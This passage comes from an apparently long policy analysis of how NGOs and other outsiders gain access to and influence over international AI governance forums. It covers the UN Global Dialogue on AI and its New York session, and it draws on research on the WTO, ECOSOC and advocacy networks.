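The ITU described the Dialogue as a correction to a system in which the countries most exposed to AI had the least say. Several participants in the July discussion agreed, calling it the first real opportunity for governments of poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the Dialogue abstract and saw no clear path from it to action.

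Reactions from civil society were more mixed. The five coalitions welcomed the co-chairs' efforts but thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and outsiders had few opportunities to talk directly with governments. Participants at the follow-up meeting complained that nobody could tell how their contributions had affected the outcome. Global Partners Digital rates the Dialogue as "partly open", with "medium barriers" to meaningful participation.

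Complaints about influence are easier to justify than complaints about admission. Organisations could register with a letter, write to the co-chairs and apply to moderate a theme, but nobody had to explain what happened to their suggestions. A table showing which proposals the co-chairs had accepted, and why they had left out the rest, would take little work to produce and would not require any government to give up power.

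Aneja and Gupta also regret that the United States stayed "outside of or peripheral to" the event. Strickland spoke for the United States, but at a working level. More generous rules for NGOs would not have changed this. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a forum in which the US government takes little interest has limited influence over them.

### What is settled for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. About 100 people attended the first consultation in November, at which Cha began collecting member states' views, according to Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026). The Center on International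 Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations.

More is at stake in New York than in Geneva, because Williams and Cha must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments will have to accept the wording, whereas two ambassadors wrote the Geneva summary by themselves. Under the resolution, the co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account. This gives stakeholders a reason to write to them but no right to attend the consultations.

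The organisers have not yet published registration rules for New York. Many participants will need American visas, and the venue has its own system of passes. The five coalitions want the organisers to keep holding online and regional consultations beforehand, and to create a way for people to contribute if they cannot attend or do not get a chance to speak.

The resolution mandates only one more session of the Dialogue, its second, although the Panel members who report to it have terms that run into 2029. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel when it reviews the Compact, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

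## What research shows about access and influence

The Global Dialogue admits outsiders more easily than the Geneva weapons talks do, and older international organisations show a similar pattern. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) compared the rules of 298 councils, committees, secretariats and other bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010, counting both companies and NGOs as outsiders. In 2010, human rights bodies were the most open, bodies dealing with security and finance were the least open, and 86 bodies in the sample admitted no outsiders.

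### Why international organisations open up

Tallberg and colleagues scored each written arrangement for outsiders with a formula:

Score = (depth + range) × permanence × legal basis

Depth measures what outsiders may do, from nothing (0) to voting or bringing a legal complaint (4). Range measures how many of them qualify, also from 0 to 4. A permanent right has a weight of 1 and access by invitation 0.5. The legal basis counts as 1.5 if it is a treaty, 1 if it is a decision such as an ECOSOC resolution, and 0.5 if it is a decision by officials. A body's score is the average of its arrangements.

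Consultative status scores 5 because a resolution gives NGOs that meet certain conditions (range 2) a permanent right to speak at meetings (depth 3). ECOSOC's other arrangements were weaker and reduced its average to 2.4, still three times the sample mean. An AI summit where the host invites a few selected guests to speak would score only 1, or (3 + 1) × 0.5 × 0.5. Those guests may meet more powerful people than NGOs do at ECOSOC, but they have no right to be invited again.

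The study then tested several explanations for openness. Bodies were more open if their members were democracies, or if governments had reasons to break their agreements and outsiders could report violations. After 1990, bodies that ran projects on the ground were also more open. Bodies that worked on security were much less open. Protests and press coverage explained little.

Technical complexity made no clear difference to access, which is surprising because people often justify it by the need for expertise. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that organisations may create their own expert bodies instead, as the UN did when it set up its scientific panel on AI. AI summits also lack one of the usual reasons for openness, because their declarations are voluntary and governments have little need for NGOs to monitor compliance.

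Later research qualifies the result on democracy. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members was related to design only in general-purpose organisations. This mix may help explain access at the General Assembly, but probably not at specialised bodies such as the ITU.

The 2014 study covers only formal rules, so it would not have captured cases where CCW chairs let NGOs speak more freely than the written rules required.

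### Who comes when the doors open

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has admitted interest groups to its ministerial conferences since 1996. Hanegraaff, Beyers and Braun (2011), in *Open the door to more of the same?*, identified 1,992 groups that attended the first seven. Their figures for four of the conferences show who came:

| Share of groups attending | Singapore 1996 | Seattle 1999 | Doha 2001 | Geneva 2009 |
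|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 35% | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Public interest groups | 36% | 35% | 35% | 39% |
| Trade unions | 11% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| From developed countries | 59% | 81% | 71% | 53% |
| From North America | 22% | 54% | 27% | 20% |
| From Africa | 5% | 4% | 9% | 16% |

Business did not crowd out public interest groups at WTO ministerial conferences, though unions remained scarce. Location strongly affected who attended, and the North American share of groups fell by half between Seattle and Doha. The same effect would favour European groups at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

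Hanegraaff and colleagues conclude that openness did not make the groups more diverse overall. Agricultural groups, for example, rose from 11% to 42% of the economic interests represented. The main exception was geographic diversity, which increased after Seattle as the share of groups from poorer countries grew.

Of the 714 groups that first attended in Seattle, 29% went to Doha and 16% went to Geneva ten years later. High attendance at one conference can therefore hide how few organisations stay long enough to learn how the talks work.

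WTO attendance is also a poor measure of influence. Interest groups received badges similar to journalists' badges and could not enter the negotiations. A company with good contacts in its trade ministry needed such a badge less than a small charity did.

### When NGOs gain influence

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring influence, using a survey of 423 organisations involved in the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. In the paper, "NGO" includes business associations as well as charities, unions and research institutes.

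One theory is that officials give NGOs access in exchange for information. Officials need expertise and information about the people their decisions affect, which they cannot easily gather themselves. They know that an NGO will select facts that suit its cause, but they accept some bias because the information is free of charge.

Each group rated its own impact on a scale from 1 to 10. At the UN, groups that very commonly supplied information scored about 2.3 points higher than similar groups that supplied none. Having many opportunities for involvement, rather than none, added about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at its environment programme and 3.6 at the regional organisations. Supplying information made no clear difference at the regional organisations, where more of the groups worked on human rights and security.

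Neither staff size nor public campaigning systematically predicted influence. A French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message is "useless" if it cannot fit into the diplomatic process. Some observers fit their input into that process during the chair's consultations on autonomous weapons by proposing changes to particular clauses.

The survey has two important weaknesses. Organisations may misjudge their own influence, although the study found no sign that particular types did so more than others. Officials may also give more access to groups they already agree with, in which case access and influence would rise together without one causing the other. This second weakness is a serious problem when applying the result to AI summits, where the host picks both the subject and the guests.

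The finding about staff applies only to organisations that already take part. About half of the organisations that did not respond to the telephone survey cited a lack of resources, so the poorest groups may be missing from the results.

### Counts from AI forums

Recent studies of AI governance have mostly counted governments and documents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a count of participation in seven major initiatives. Only 7 of the UN's 193 members took part in all of them, while 118, mostly from the Global South, took part in none. This also affects NGOs excluded from a meeting, because a government that is absent too cannot present their arguments there. But the result depends on which initiatives are counted, since 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue.

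*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Five Latin American countries helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. By contrast, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration from an AI summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Governments seem more willing to support a text from a process that their own region leads, though a non-binding declaration is also easier to endorse than a treaty.

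*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses 13 international and European documents on AI, six of them by hand. It identifies 75 concepts in those six, 18 of which appear in all of them. The EU's AI Act contains 59 and the OECD's recommendation on AI contains 39. Rights feature prominently in several of the documents, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

None of these counts shows who put an idea into a text. The tallies of speakers at AI for Good and of organisers in New Delhi show who took part, but not what governments did with their arguments. A better study would trace one demand through the participant list, statements, drafts and final text, and include forums where the demand failed.

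### The filter inside advocacy networks

Advocacy groups can pass over an issue before anyone applies for accreditation. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigns have won bans on some weapons while at least as many comparable weapons attracted no campaign. Carpenter argues that the best-connected organisations in an advocacy network have an important influence on which causes attract campaigns. Activists bring them new causes, and other groups tend to join the ones they adopt. A cause that these organisations decline struggles to find partners, whatever the accreditation rules allow.

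Autonomous weapons are one of Carpenter's examples. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, activists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had warned about them since 2004, but other advocacy groups mostly ignored their calls for a ban. In 2012, Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known organisations in the field, published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, which became Stop Killer Robots.

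Military technology also advanced during those eight years, so Human Rights Watch may have acted because the danger had become more credible. That would not explain why the other organisations waited for Human Rights Watch and then joined so quickly. Still, one case is not enough to establish how often gatekeepers decide the outcome. Other scholars give more weight to the wider community of professional campaigners, who know each other and compete for control of issues, which would make it harder for any single organisation to block a cause.

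Gatekeeping by leading NGOs can be useful because large organisations have limited staff and diplomats might ignore a hundred unrelated campaigns. But these NGOs answer to their own boards and donors when they choose which campaigns to support, and activists they reject have no right of appeal.

The gatekeepers' position has also changed since 2012, because Stop Killer Robots is now a large coalition. A group with a new concern about autonomous weapons has to persuade the coalition or compete with it for delegates' attention. If the hypothetical NGO in Maputo joined and the coalition left image labellers out of its statements, diplomats would not hear about the labellers, even if every member had a badge. Researchers could look for this filtering by comparing members' own publications with the coalition's statements at meetings.

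### Other explanations for what diplomats hear

To show that a rule affected what diplomats heard, researchers would need a case in which the rule changed and other influences stayed roughly the same. Six other influences could produce a similar result:

| Explanation | Evidence that would separate it from the rules |
|---|---|
| Host and great-power priorities | The subject changes with the host while the guests stay the same |
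| Company lobbying | Drafts adopt companies' wording even where companies and NGOs have equal access |
| Funding of advocacy | Statements on a subject increase after donors start to pay for work on it, under unchanged rules |
| Press coverage | Delegates raise a subject after heavy coverage, even in meetings closed to NGOs |
| Expert reports | Delegates repeat a report's particular findings, whoever else is in the room |
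| Direct work with capitals and missions | Governments that an NGO has lobbied adopt its position, while similar governments do not |

The evidence of influence is strongest for hosts. The Seoul summit reused the Bletchley invitation list but had a wider agenda. India then wanted to move the discussion towards "demonstrable impact", according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) also describes a shift in priorities from Bletchley to New Delhi, where the summit treated AI as a path to development as well as a source of risk.

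The treatment of open-source AI, which others can inspect and adapt, changed in the same way. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) reports that people at Bletchley condemned it as a security risk, opinion began to shift in Paris, and participants in New Delhi recognised its importance. Mozilla promotes open source, so it is not a neutral source. But it had already been admitted at Bletchley, and that was not enough to win the argument there.

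Supporters of wider access think it has influenced the AI summits. Hickok and colleagues think that growing participation helped bring equity and sovereignty into the summits, and an opinion article in Deccan Herald sees the influence of the few civil society guests at Bletchley in the chair's summary. Both claims are plausible, but India and the United States were already making some of the same points. A passage that no government had wanted beforehand would be better evidence of the guests' influence.

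Great powers can also create forums with different participants. In October 2023, China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that treats states as the only proper actors in international cooperation on AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 40 states attended its workshops, and representatives of around 100 states joined a related group on building AI capacity.

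Evidence on company lobbying is less direct. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), which compares AI rules in the EU, the United States, Britain and China, concludes that well-funded technology companies sometimes overshadow civil society. This is a general judgement about domestic policy, but if ministries listen mainly to companies at home, their diplomats may repeat the companies' arguments abroad. In the survey by Tallberg and colleagues, organisations at the UN that often worked with for-profit groups rated their own influence higher.

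Donors may have most of their effect before a meeting begins, by deciding which organisations exist and what they study. The survey could not detect this because it reached only organisations that already had some funding. A researcher could compare the dates of large grants for work on loss of control or labour rights with the dates when new groups on each subject began to register.

Press coverage does not explain very well why campaigners targeted autonomous weapons. Carpenter points out that these weapons did not yet exist and the public barely knew about them, while drones were already a popular concern. Coverage may matter more once a campaign has started.

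Expert reports do not need accreditation to reach delegates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that Britain published its own report on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley and that an interim scientific report followed in Seoul. The British report is hard to separate from the host's priorities because the host wrote it. The UN's scientific panel will allow a better test of such reports' influence because it reports every year while the co-chairs of the Dialogue change.

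Influence is hardest to observe when interest groups work with governments. A count of accredited NGOs would have left out the few groups that attended WTO conferences as members of national delegations. Joining a delegation let these groups follow the talks more closely but required them to keep confidences and moderate their public positions.

### Does wider access improve decisions?

The practical argument for wider access has four premises:

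1. People outside government know things about AI's dangers that diplomats need and lack.
2. Wider access brings more of these people into the room.
3. Delegates use what they hear.
4. The decisions improve by enough to justify any cost in time and privacy.

The premise that governments need outside knowledge is the easiest to defend. They depend on developers to explain what the most advanced models can do, and few foreign ministries know how image labellers work. An expert panel can fill some of these gaps, but it relies on published research, which may not exist for new harms or for harms to people few academics study.

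Critics reply that open access mainly admits groups that can afford to travel. The WTO figures partly support them, since more than half of the groups still came from developed countries in 2009. But restricting access would not help poorer groups, because a small organisation may have no other way to meet a diplomat, while a wealthy one can visit ministries and hold receptions. It would be better to combine open access with travel funds, online participation and limits on how many speakers one interest can supply.

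Delegates do not always use what they hear. The survey links access with influence, but CCW delegates repeatedly heard the case for banning weapons that target people and did not put a ban in the text.

The premise that outside participation improves decisions has the least evidence. The survey measured whether NGOs thought they had influenced policy, and NGO influence can make policy worse. Outsiders may also slow agreement. Tallberg and colleagues accept that governments sometimes want secrecy while they try out compromises, which helps explain why decision-making bodies are less open than others. Organisers can limit the delay by hearing outsiders before drafting starts and letting delegates bargain in private.

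Another argument for access is that it is fair for people to have a say in decisions that affect them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes a similar case for involving more countries and adds that AI rules must be global to be effective. The second point applies to governments rather than NGOs, because admitting more NGOs would not bind a country that stayed outside the agreement.

Another objection to the fairness argument is that NGOs lack a mandate from the people they speak for. Development and Cooperation's *Unequal partners* describes how groups in poorer countries depend on international NGOs and do not have equal access to governments. Large consultations do not solve this problem. The UN consulted nearly ten million people on its Sustainable Development Goals, but *The Representativeness of Global Deliberation* (Sénit, Biermann and Kalfagianni, 2017) argues that the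 limited legitimacy of such exercises restricts what they can do for democracy.

*The stakeholder model paradox* (2017) cites studies in which non-state groups did not regard more open international organisations as more legitimate. In a CIVICUS survey, 80% of respondents rated civil society's access to intergovernmental organisations as "very poor, poor or okay", but that total is hard to interpret because it combines negative ratings with "okay".

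The objection about mandates is strong when an NGO claims to represent millions of people but weak when it offers evidence, because observers do not vote and nobody needs to be elected to give evidence. The group in Maputo could report what 200 image labellers had told it about their pay and working conditions, explain how it chose them, and let delegates judge the evidence. To learn which treaty terms the labellers would accept, delegates would need to hear from a union or another body that the labellers had chosen.
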